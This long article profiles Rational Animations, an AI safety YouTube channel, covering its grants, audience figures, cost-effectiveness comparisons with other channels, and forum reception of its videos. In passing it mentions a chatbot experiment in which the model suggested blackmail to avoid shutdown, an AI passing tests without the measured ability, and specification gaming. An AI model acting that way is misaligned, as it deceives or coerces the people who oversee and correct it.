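# Rational Animations as AI safety outreach: audience, reception and criticism

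## The channel, its funding and the size of its audience

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that publishes animated videos about AI safety, rationality and effective altruism. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and the channel's AI safety videos mainly cover the risk that very capable AI escapes human control. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and its donors are a main source of money for AI safety. On 17 August 2026 the channel had about 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views, according to *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, which the analytics company OutlierKit generated with AI from public YouTube data.

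The founders are Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple since 2016, according to Ascani's post *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking for board members*. They started the project in February 2021, and Ascani, who posts online as "Writer", announced it that May. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) described a long-term mission of bringing ideas about rationality and EA to a broader audience, with fundraisers along the way, and did not mention AI. "Rationality" here refers to the rationalist community, the readers and writers around the forum LessWrong, who study clear thinking and have long warned about AI. Writer hoped to turn LessWrong articles into videos but promised not to advertise the forum heavily, because he feared that too many newcomers would spoil it. The first animated videos explained Bitcoin, the halo effect (the habit of crediting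 good-looking people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long a task will take).

The channel later focused more on AI. In June 2023, *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* (Writer, 2023) advertised for a specialist when the studio had only two regularly active writers. Of the twelve videos that Writer posted to LessWrong from September 2023 to the end of 2024, three explained AI directly, on subjects such as specification gaming, in which an AI follows the letter of its instructions but misses their intent. Three more were fables that can be read as being about AI, including "That Alien Message" and "The King and the Golem". The other six covered subjects such as extreme poverty, deaths from diarrhoea and uploading minds to computers. Five of the next six videos, from January to July 2025, were about AI. One came out of a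 partnership with ControlAI, a British campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI.

By April 2025 the channel's description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), presented a remote international team of about 40 with a particular focus on AI safety, who called themselves "fans of dogs, stories, animation, learning, and doing good". The channel's recurring characters are cartoon dogs and sometimes cats. Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator* notes that the narrator is Robert Miles, who has posted videos about AI safety for more than a decade and also runs his own YouTube channel.

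Not every viewer liked the channel's dogs. *ElectroSwing's Shortform*, on effective altruism's main discussion site, the EA Forum, compared eight videos from a single year. The five most viewed had no dogs or cats in their thumbnails, while the three least viewed all did. The sample is small and the videos cover different subjects, so the comparison cannot show that the animals put people off.

### Funding

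Grants pay for most of this work. vidIQ estimated that the channel earned between $454 and about $1,400 a month from YouTube in April 2025, and OutlierKit estimated $70 to $228 for August 2026, including sponsorship. Both are guesses from public data, but even the highest figure would come to less than $17,000 a year. The studio has also sold animation and writing services to outside clients since March 2024.

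The channel's first known grant came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the EA movement grow, in April 2021. Writer did not give the amount but said it would pay for the animator's equipment and six months' salary, and for a new narrator. The channel then received money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its first support came later, after a call for outreach projects that would draw more people into work on global catastrophic risks.

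| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Not stated |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000, in two grants |
| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million), later reduced |

The FTX money was for videos on rationality and EA, while all of Open Philanthropy's grants were for videos "about AI and AI risk", with rationality, EA and transformative technology as further topics. Whether such preferences bias the videos is disputed.

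The size of the 2024 grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy first announced €2,740,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the same award at €1,370,000, exactly half, in *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), and adds that the amount changed in January 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* reproduces a third version from the funder, which gives €1,379,162 and a further change in October 2025. None of the three gives a reason for the changes.

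The first change removed exactly $1,485,000 and the second added exactly $10,000. These round sums look more like decisions about payments than currency adjustments. The cut also came three months after the US tax authority, the IRS, recognised Rational Animations as a tax-exempt nonprofit in October 2024, so the funder may have redirected the second year's money to the new organisation. This is a guess that no published grant confirms. PlainCharity's *Rational Animations Inc*, which republishes IRS data, lists the nonprofit's annual revenue as only $128,000, for an unspecified year.

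The best figure for Rational Animations' total funding is $4,395,132 in grants, which the channel reported to Austin and Abramovitch. The two work with Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including videos on AI safety. Their report *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025) compared the costs and audiences of several AI safety channels, including Rational Animations. Before the channel gave them its figure, they had found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund in public records, and had added about 10% for donors they could not see.

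That total doesn't match the sum of the grants of known size, whichever amount is used for the 2024 grant. With the original amount, they add up to about $4.67 million, which is $270,000 more than the total. Using the halved amount brings the sum down to about $3.18 million and leaves $1.2 million unexplained. The EA Infrastructure Fund and smaller donors must account for some of that gap, and part of the missing half of the 2024 grant may have reached the studio by another route.

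There is no public record of a grant after February 2024. Longterm Wiki lists none, but it also omits the 2021 and 2023 awards, so later grants may be missing too. A two-year grant from February 2024 would have run out in early 2026, but the channel was still uploading in July 2026, so it presumably has a newer source of money.

When Ascani wrote about the new nonprofit, all three of its board members were employees, and two of them were the founding couple. Ascani called this "not ideal" and was looking for at least two independent members, partly so that someone without a conflict of interest could decide staff pay.

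### Subscribers and views

A subscriber is an account that follows the channel. Following is free, and people who lose interest often never unsubscribe, so the subscriber count is a better measure of past interest than of the present audience. A view is one play of one video, whether the viewer leaves after two minutes or stays to the end, and a person who watches ten videos adds ten views. After talking to creators, Austin and Abramovitch assumed that the average view covers 33% of a video. The channel's videos average between eleven and twelve minutes, so the average view would be a little under four minutes.

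vidIQ counted 351,000 subscribers and 22.94 million views on 21 April 2025. Ascani later gave 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views, in the undated call for board members. The latest dated count is OutlierKit's of 17 August 2026, with 470,000 and 34.2 million. Over those sixteen months the channel therefore gained about 119,000 subscribers and 11.3 million views. That is roughly 23,000 views a day, against just under 10,000 a day in the month before vidIQ's count.

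Much of this growth may come from Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos. Since the end of March 2025, YouTube has counted a Shorts view whenever a clip starts to play, even if the user swipes away immediately, so these views are weak evidence of attention. OutlierKit attributes 27% of the channel's views to Shorts, which would be about 9.2 million, but the same report puts the channel's short-form content at 0%. The two figures are compatible only if the first covers the channel's whole history and the second covers only its recent uploads.

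Shorts probably also explain why vidIQ counted 46 videos in April 2025 and OutlierKit counted 118 in August 2026. The studio released slightly less than one full-length video a month in the first seven months of 2025, a pace that would account for at most 16 of the 72 videos added over the sixteen months between the counts. Either vidIQ left out Shorts, or the studio uploaded several dozen of them after April 2025. If the studio uploaded them after that date, Shorts could account for most of the 11.3 million new views, in which case the audience for the full-length videos grew far less than the totals suggest.

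The choice of count also changes the averages. Dividing vidIQ's views by its 46 videos gives about 499,000 views per video, while OutlierKit's figures give about 290,000. The second average is lower because OutlierKit counts many more videos, not because the videos became less popular. The typical recent video is a better guide, and it draws about 243,000 views by OutlierKit's figures, or roughly one for every two subscribers.

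Little is known about who these viewers are. OutlierKit estimates that 85% are men, 45% are between 25 and 34, and 59% live in the United States. It has no access to YouTube's audience data and infers these figures from titles, descriptions and the other channels that viewers watch. The estimate therefore partly reflects the videos' subject matter.

### The most-viewed videos and the share about AI

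The channel's most-viewed video, "epic conway's game of life", predates Rational Animations and is unrelated to AI safety. It shows the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die. The video had 5.5 million views by August 2026, according to OutlierKit. Ascani reused a personal YouTube account created in September 2011 and kept some of its old hobby videos, including a few about Minecraft. In 2021 Writer said that the newest of them was seven years old, so the Game of Life video dates from between 2011 and about 2014. Most of the channel's audience in 2021 came from these old videos, and the Game of Life video still makes up 16% of all views.

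OutlierKit also gives counts for two recent successes. "Do they know that we know that they know?" had 659,000 views. It is about common knowledge, the game theory term for what everybody knows that everybody knows. "What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI" had 456,000. It tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it, as a warning that an AI can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Neither is among the videos that Writer had posted to LessWrong by July 2025, so both are probably later. Older videos may have more views than either. Of the three videos with known counts, only the one about the horse concerns AI.

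The AI safety audience can be roughly estimated from the topics of the channel's videos. OutlierKit sorted 48 of them by topic and put 16 under AI safety, 12 under EA and global progress, and 7 under parables, some of which are about AI. The other 13 cover cosmology, reasoning and mathematics. Excluding Shorts and the Game of Life video, the channel has about 19.5 million views. If videos on every topic averaged the same number of views, the AI safety videos would account for about 6.5 million, or about 9.3 million with all the parables included. Some of the Shorts are presumably about AI as well and would add to this. The estimate relies on an automated classification and a guess that views are evenly spread, but both figures are well under half of the channel's total of 34.2 million views.

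## Value for money beside Robert Miles and other channels

Rational Animations has received about $4.4 million in grants, and several other AI safety channels have reached large audiences for far less. The September 2025 report by Austin and Abramovitch ranked about ten channels and podcasts by how much viewing each dollar bought. Abramovitch wanted AI safety to have something like GiveWell, the charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so donors can check them.

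### How the measure works

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), which is one minute of video watched by one person, scaled up or down by three scores:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message

Multiplying the first three terms gives unweighted viewer-minutes. Audience quality is 1 for a random person from the world's population and higher for viewers with more influence or money. Abramovitch expected most channels to score between 1 and 10, though he suggested that an audience of only the US president might score a billion.

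Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to the average video on Robert Miles's own channel. An evaluator who would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's gives the other video a fidelity of 0.5. Alignment measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to pursue careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible.

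If a twelve-minute video gets a million views and people watch a third of it on average, it yields four million viewer-minutes. Multiplying that by an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and an alignment score of 1 gives eight million QAVM.

Many of these figures are estimates. Some creators sent Abramovitch their viewing data, but for Rational Animations he took the view counts from YouTube and assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video on average. That looks about right for videos of this length. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety podcasts and TikTok clips, reported about 40% for a good twelve-minute video of his, but only 12% for his most viewed podcasts, so the assumption probably overstates viewing time for podcasts. Costs include unpaid work, valued at the creator's market wage, and are net of any revenue. The three quality scores are Abramovitch's judgements, and he invited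 readers to substitute their own.

### A low rank for the most-viewed channel

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the comparison but came eighth in QAVM per dollar. It was also eighth in plain viewer-minutes per dollar, so the quality scores did not cause the low rank. Abramovitch blamed the cost, writing that the studio had spent more than everyone else combined. His figures support this, as the costs that he or his commenters stated for six other projects, including $1 million for Miles, total about $2.6 million.

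Michael Dickens, commenting on the post, calculated from the same data that Rational Animations got about 5 views per dollar, which implies some 22 million views. At a little under four minutes each, that makes roughly 84 million viewer-minutes, or 19 per dollar. Abramovitch rated the channel's audience 4 and rated no channel except Miles's above about 0.5 for fidelity, so the adjusted figure can't be much above 38 QAVM per dollar. He put good AI safety channels at 150 to 300.

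Rational Animations got about twice as much attention per dollar as an advertiser would, and its viewers chose to watch. Austin and Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent on promoting existing YouTube videos or on a Super Bowl advert buys about 8 viewer-minutes, excluding the cost of making the video. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10.

The estimate of 19 may still be too high. Abramovitch's script collected every video on a channel, so it presumably included the old Game of Life video, which has 5.5 million views and was not funded by the grants. Without that video, the channel gets about 4 views per dollar. Counting only videos about AI would give at most about 2, but that is too strict because the grants also paid for videos on other subjects.

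### How much depends on what is counted

Such results can change greatly depending on the data used and the videos counted. Abramovitch credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar. Miles replied that YouTube's records for his channel showed 46.4 million minutes. He also asked for credit for his videos on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and estimated that they added 97.3 million. The total is about 144 million, or 121 million without the earliest Computerphile videos, which he made before he had any grants.

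Miles also disputed the cost. He asked an AI research tool to add up his grants, and it found only about $300,000. Austin answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up while funding himself, at roughly $100,000 a year for ten years. Another commenter pointed out that some of the grant money had gone to projects other than videos.

| Viewing counted for Miles | Viewer-minutes per dollar at $1 million | At $300,000 |
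|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate for his channel (31.6 million) | 32 | 105 |
| YouTube's records for his channel (46.4 million) | 46 | 155 |
| With the later Computerphile videos (121 million) | 121 | 404 |
| With all the Computerphile videos (144 million) | 144 | 479 |

The highest figure is fifteen times the lowest, and neither allows a fair comparison. The lowest uses a viewing estimate that was a third too low. The highest omits Miles's unpaid years and, apparently, whatever Computerphile spent on filming and editing. Using measured viewing on his own channel and counting his time gives Miles 46 viewer-minutes per dollar, a little over twice the estimate of 19 for Rational Animations. If Abramovitch's script underestimated Rational Animations' viewing by the same proportion, the channel's figure would rise to about 28, narrowing the gap further.

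Based on the table's figures, before any quality scores are applied, Miles is somewhere between slightly better value and 25 times better value than Rational Animations.

Dickens objected to counting minutes at all. He argued that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first, so the measure favours long videos. He ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, with 36. Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5. Rational Animations came ninth in this ranking and in two others that combined views with minutes. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. He thought that each extra minute is worth only slightly less than the one before, and that changing a career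 often takes one to three years of contact with a set of ideas.

The podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, probably should not have ranked above Rational Animations. Trazzi noticed that the 17 million views listed for the podcast were the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had about 1 million. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel. With the smaller number, the podcast drops from 35 views per dollar to 2, and Rational Animations moves up to eighth on Dickens's list. Errors of this size could change the order in the middle of the table, but they would not bring Rational Animations near the top.

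### The audience scores

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a quality score of 12 and Rational Animations' a 4, which widens the gap between the channels considerably. His evidence was an informal poll of about 50 people, whom he asked, in varying words, which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch found this surprising because Miles's view counts are modest, and thought Miles's score should perhaps be even higher.

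This is weak evidence for a threefold difference. Abramovitch added the audience score because of these answers, so the poll is not an independent check on it. He also did not poll a sample of either channel's viewers. People who can name a favourite AI safety creator are mostly interested in the subject already, so the poll leaves out viewers who stopped after one video or never took their interest further.

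Trazzi raised a different objection, that people think of Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their face. Someone who found Miles in 2017 has also had years to change career, while Rational Animations began only in 2021 and turned towards AI later. And since Miles narrates Rational Animations, a viewer who got interested through the studio's videos might well name Miles. Trazzi was not neutral, because Abramovitch had given Trazzi's own work a very low score, but here he was defending someone else's channel.

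Even if Rational Animations also scored 12, its maximum would rise from about 38 to about 115 QAVM per dollar, still below Abramovitch's range for good channels. Nick Laing shows the studio's videos to groups of friends and thought Abramovitch had underrated them. But he was "gobsmacked" by the $4 million and said he would probably rather fund AI in Context.

When Austin and Abramovitch published the comparison, Manifund was considering a fellowship for video creators at a venue called Mox. Mox later used the comparison to advertise the fellowship, claiming that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys "approximately 120 viewer minutes". That is about six times the estimate for Rational Animations, which the quoted pitch does not mention. Abramovitch had warned that the results should not cause large shifts in funding.

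### The channels in 2026

Rational Animations still has the largest following of the four main channels, with 470,000 subscribers in August 2026 according to OutlierKit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which does not mention Rational Animations, reported that Drew Spartz's channel Species had more than 300,000 in April. AI in Context had gained about 247,000 from its first two long videos by December 2025. *YouTube Influencers*, a directory from the marketing company Stormy AI, listed Miles with 167,000 in January 2026.

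The newer channels have the most viewed individual videos. AI in Context's first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2026 that it had passed 10 million views and that the channel's second, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had passed 3 million. Spartz also has a video with 10 million views, about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". Rational Animations' most viewed AI video, among those with known counts, was made with ControlAI and had 1.4 million views by September 2025.

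The costs differ even more than the views. 80,000 Hours put the cost of the first AI in Context video at about $160,000, including staff time. By December 2025, people had watched it for 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes), or about 525 minutes per dollar. By the rough estimate above, that is as much viewing as everything Rational Animations had published by September 2025. The second video cost about $174,000 and had 419,000 hours of viewing, or 144 minutes per dollar. Viewers watched 29% of the first video on average and 35% of the second, which supports Abramovitch's figure of 33%.

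Comparing Rational Animations' average, which covers years of hits and failures, with a new channel's first big success is partly unfair. 80,000 Hours had expected the first AI in Context video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and channels that only meet their expectations, or fall short of them, rarely appear in comparisons like this one. It also promoted the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and the $160,000 doesn't include the cost of building that list over the years. Still, the second AI in Context video got much less attention than the first and did about seven times better per dollar than Rational Animations' average.

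AI in Context is better value because its videos drew millions of views, while most of Rational Animations' draw a few hundred thousand. This is so even though Rational Animations spends less per video, about $96,000 if its $4.4 million is spread over the 46 videos that vidIQ counted in April 2025. A newer estimate of the studio's value for money isn't possible because it has published no costs since September 2025 and many of its recent views may come from Shorts.

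Even these channels' most popular videos are a small part of what people see about AI. *Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 analysis of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos, found that videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by three to one. Existential risk accounted for 8% of views of the videos resisting AI. The analysis covers the two platforms generally and does not name Rational Animations.

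### What viewers do

None of these figures measures the effect of watching. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. 80,000 Hours admitted it had no good data on who watches its videos or whether they behave differently afterwards. It guessed that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading its website, a range wide enough to reverse most of the rankings above.

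The closest thing to a direct test is the number of emails viewers sent to politicians. In May 2025 Siliconversations, a smaller channel with funding from the Future of Life Institute, released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which showed viewers how to write to their representatives using a tool ControlAI built. Trazzi reported more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 per hundred views.

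The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views as the smaller channel's. Trazzi, who had talked to people at ControlAI, said it led to far fewer emails but gave no number. Any total under 2,000 would be less than 0.15 emails per hundred views, so the smaller channel's video led to at least 17 times as many emails per view. This second-hand account is the only published evidence of what viewers did after watching a Rational Animations video.

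The two videos differed in how strongly they urged viewers to act. Trazzi thought Siliconversations succeeded because its video was entirely about emailing and its presenter was "relentless" about it, whereas a general video about AI risk with a link attached makes it easy for viewers to do nothing. If so, the result is evidence more about the call to action than about Rational Animations' audience. The studio could test this by making a video devoted entirely to a call to action. The count also measures emails, not senders, and nobody has shown that the emails changed a politician's mind.

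The partnership gave ControlAI a larger audience than it could easily have reached alone. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Trazzi acknowledged that the much larger audience of the Rational Animations video might eventually lead to many people doing useful things. Austin made a similar distinction between introducing people to a subject, persuading them to act and informing those who already work on it. A video that introduces a subject well may still be bad at persuading people to act.

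That defence is reasonable, since few people change career after one video. But it could also be used to excuse any disappointing result, unless somebody follows viewers long enough to see what they do. 80,000 Hours has at least started to give its viewers clearer next steps, with a new web page for people who want to learn more or find work in the field.

### Whether videos change minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about such risks, has used a better design, questioning the same people before and after they read an article or watch a video. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten of these surveys, each of 50 people, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. On average, 40% either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher afterwards.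 The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

The videos in the first study were a compilation of warnings by Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking; none was by Rational Animations. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, all from established news organisations, on 350 Americans. About 30% of those who saw the Fox News items became more aware, against 52% for The Economist. Participants also trusted Fox less, and greater trust in a source generally went with a larger effect. This may put any YouTube channel at a disadvantage, because people in the first study trusted mainstream media more than YouTube.

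The effects are probably smaller than they look. People who have just watched a warning about AI can guess what the second questionnaire is meant to measure, and no comparison group watched something else. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website whose users are more liberal and better educated than the general public. Otto cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect lasts, and later gave 22% as the average share of people whose minds stayed changed.

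The design would be simple to adapt to Rational Animations. Half the participants would watch one of its videos, the other half would watch something unrelated, and both groups would answer the same questions again some months later. No such experiment on the channel appears to be public, and neither does any survey that asks people in AI safety how they entered the field and names Rational Animations in its results. Only three people credited Miles, but the studio has no comparable published figure.

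Public awareness of extinction risk from AI has risen, as the channel hopes. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counted people as aware if they listed AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was about 7% in December 2022. In 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported a further rise and suggested that it was caused by faster progress in AI and heavy press coverage of AI systems going rogue. A national survey cannot separate one YouTube channel's contribution from these other influences.

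## Reception among rationalists and effective altruists

Rational Animations posts its videos on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where readers often know the subject better than most viewers do. They comment on the channel itself rather than on AI safety videos in general. Most of them already share the channel's views, so their praise is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Their corrections are more useful, because many of them have read the work that the videos adapt.

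### The first videos

The first reactions were cautious. Writer announced the channel on the EA Forum on 30 May 2021, and within twenty minutes Nathan_Barnard replied that linking EA and rationality in public was risky because rationality makes enemies. He cited a Reddit forum hostile to rationalists and the dispute between The New York Times and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Linch replied the same day that the worry was reasonable but "something of a lost cause". The next day, Neel Nanda defended the link, saying that he had discovered EA through the rationalist community and might not have got involved otherwise. Writer also asked that day why people were downvoting the post so much, though it eventually recovered to 43 points.

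On 6 June, a week after the announcement, michaelchen suggested that the titles had put people off. Forum readers couldn't tell from "How Does Bitcoin Work?" or "Why Your Life Is Harder When You Are Ugly" that the videos had anything to do with rationality. michaelchen also found one argument weak. A video about "cringe" claimed that anyone who honestly seeks the truth will at some point look embarrassing to most people, but its only example was someone admitting to an obsession with Japanese culture, which is confessing something about oneself rather than discovering something about the world. michaelchen thought the animation was "really awesome" but wanted people inside and outside the movement to check the scripts, because a bad first impression of EA could last for years.

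MichaelA had similar concerns about accidental harm, and on 20 June added two about appearance. The old Minecraft videos made the channel look unfocused, and the red writing on an arm in its artwork looked like cuts in the skin. The first point hurt Writer. One of those videos showed a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, that he had built in the game at 17 and considered one of the coolest things he had ever done.

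### The longtermism video

That summer the channel released its first video narrated by Robert Miles, an introduction to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The video drew on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people. By that estimate, the video said, every second of delay in settling space means 100 trillion fewer lives. It argued that preventing a catastrophe matters far more, since cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as speeding up progress by 10 million years.

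EA Forum readers found two errors in the video's statement that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction at about one in six. Fin pointed out that Ord's estimate covers only this century. The user Writer added a clarification to the video's description, but it still referred to extinction. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse or dystopia, so Writer replaced the clarification with a reader's corrected wording. MichaelA said neither error was critical and was glad the video existed, but thought more people should check future scripts.

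Other readers objected to the reasoning. One had to pause the video to work out where the 10 million years came from, and guessed that Bostrom was assuming a civilisation that lasts a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million. The same reader later looked at the paper and found that, unlike the video, it first explains that galaxies last for billions of years, which makes the figure much easier to understand. On LessWrong, a commenter called it "rhetorically sneaky" to count people who never come into existence as "lives lost".

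On the EA Forum, Aaron Gertler was impressed by the video's quality but expected its huge numbers to make some people roll their eyes. Writer answered that a YouTube video has to be as interesting as possible without being wrong, and that safety and engagement seemed to conflict. Gertler disagreed in this case. He found the calculations one of the slower parts of the video, so he thought smaller numbers and a more vivid picture of the future might have been both safer and more engaging. He also pointed out that all twelve characters he counted looked white, and Writer said the animator was already addressing this.

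The reader who had questioned the 10 million years gave the harshest verdict, saying they would not show the video to newcomers because it wasn't good enough for more people to see. Writer was alarmed and asked whether the video did more harm than good, adding that a channel that did enough harm "ought to be nuked". The reader then withdrew that implication, saying they had no strong opinion on whether the video was harmful overall, but that a little more feedback could have made it clearly better.

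Writer already believed that people feared the channel would do harm. His posts were getting few upvotes and some downvotes, and much of the criticism seemed to him to avoid the main issue. He concluded that the artistic style put people off in a way they couldn't explain. MichaelA suggested instead that many readers may not have known what to think, and so hadn't voted, because effective altruists had made few videos and hardly any funny animated ones. He advised Writer to judge the channel by its YouTube audience and the opinions of people with relevant experience, because forum votes were a poor guide to its reach or value.

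Both explanations are plausible, but at least one commenter stated the fear directly. This commenter found the earlier videos hard to trust, could not tell whether they were legitimate science or "buzzfeed-level rigour", and worried that they would attract the wrong people to EA and repel the right ones. The commenter thought the longtermism video was much better.

### What the channel changed

Writer took most of the advice. He changed the titles and thumbnails, removed the arm from the cover image and hid the weaker of two Minecraft videos about digital circuits. He also deleted EA from the channel's description and planned to mention the movement as little as possible, so that any mistakes would do less damage to its reputation.

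He expected to relax that last rule as the channel grew, and soon did. In 2022 the Forethought Foundation, an organisation promoting longtermism, asked for a video to accompany the launch of William MacAskill's book on the subject, *What We Owe the Future*, and gave Writer an advance copy. The request came about a year after forum readers had debated whether the channel's videos were good enough to share. The new video also corrected some claims in the channel's first one on longtermism.

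The channel also began asking for criticism of scripts before animating them. A list of Writer's posts from April 2024 includes one offering a reward for feedback on a screenplay about AI risk.

### Praise for the adaptations

The first clear success on the forums was a two-part explanation of a theory by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson wanted to explain why humans seem to have appeared very early compared with all the civilisations that could arise over the life of the universe. He proposes that some civilisations become "grabby", meaning that they expand rapidly and occupy the planets where later ones would have evolved. If so, any civilisation that sees empty space around it must be an early one. The EA Forum's topic page *Grabby aliens* lists the first part, dated 22 September 2021, with 57 points and the second, from that November, with 29.

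Commenters on *Robin Hanson's Grabby Aliens model explained* praised its balance of detail and entertainment. One had heard people call the video "surprisingly good" and agreed after watching it. This viewer liked the "cute dog aliens" and found the video easy enough to follow while relaxing after work. LessWrong promoted the post to its curated selection. The curator had repeatedly given up on Hanson's blog posts about the theory and found the video and its transcript a much easier introduction.

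Hanson endorsed the video on Twitter, and Writer thanked him for the views this brought. This is the clearest public reaction from an author whose work the channel has animated. It is hard to find comparable comments from Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose stories the channel has also adapted.

In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2021, Steven Byrnes called the video "lovely and well-crafted" and faithful to the paper, but voted strongly against including it among the year's best because he objected to the theory. Hanson's surprise that humans are early depends on treating humanity as a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist, and Byrnes saw no reason to think that anything like such a draw had taken place. Another reader argued that the theory replaces one coincidence with another. If grabby civilisations fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives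 will belong to one, so it would be a coincidence that we do not. Hanson replied that humans are bound to be unusual in some ways, and that no theory can explain them all.

Byrnes's objection applies to much of what the channel makes. Checking a script against its source will catch a misquoted estimate but not an error in the source, and viewers may take a polished animation as an endorsement. The risk is smaller with fiction, which the channel sometimes narrates word for word, as it did with Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*.

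By 2023 readers no longer worried about production quality. *The Goddess of Everything Else*, which Rational Animations released on 13 July 2023, adapts a Scott Alexander story about competition and cooperation. The science communicator Liv Boeree voices its goddesses. One LessWrong reader called the work "professional quality now" and considered replacing a twelve-year-old profile picture with a frame from the video. Another liked it but thought the ending might be naive, because they doubted that life would be worth much without struggle. By April 2024 the video's post was the most upvoted of Writer's posts on LessWrong. A job advertisement came second, so votes there reflect interest in the project as well as the quality of the videos.

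Some people who liked the videos did not want their viewers invited to LessWrong. In *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?*, Writer reopened the question, which he had settled cautiously in 2021. One participant thought that many newcomers might come even without an invitation, and favoured inviting viewers only once the site had the tools to handle a large influx. Writer decided to wait. He said any trial would probably follow a suggestion from a user called the gears to ascension to put the invitation in a technical video that fewer people would watch, so that mostly suitable newcomers would follow it.

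### Disagreement over a funny video

In early 2024 the channel described a 2019 mistake at OpenAI. The company was training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters would score highly. A coding error, possibly a single missing minus sign, reversed the goal, so the model learned to produce whatever the raters liked least. The raters gave sexually explicit text very low scores, and by the next morning the model was producing only that.

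Commenters on *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* disagreed about whether the joke helped. One reader, who named Rational Animations and the science channel Kurzgesagt as joint favourites and recommended it "highly to friends", valued the video for connecting a theoretical danger to a real event. Another called it a "major messaging miss" and predicted that people would miss the intended message. A third mocked the stakes, noting that the only actual harm was that some content moderators were annoyed.

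Writer found the YouTube comments acceptable, ranging from jokes to decent points, but admitted that worse ones under earlier videos had lowered his standards. Comments are a poor test, since most viewers never leave one. The admirer thought the channel did very well at informing the "average" nerd, but that its videos probably contained too much information for a mainstream audience.

### Errors in later scripts

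Readers kept finding mistakes after the studio became more professional. The most technical mistake was in a 2025 video, which claimed that a large enough AI model should be able to do any intellectual task a human can and showed the universal approximation theorem on screen as support. Roughly, by this theorem, a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as you like.

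A LessWrong commenter objected that this is also true of much simpler tools, such as polynomials, and doesn't show how well a trained network will handle cases it has not seen. Another added that a giant lookup table could do the same, given unlimited space. The network the theorem requires can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain why networks of practical size work. The video's conclusion may still be right, but the theorem does not support it.

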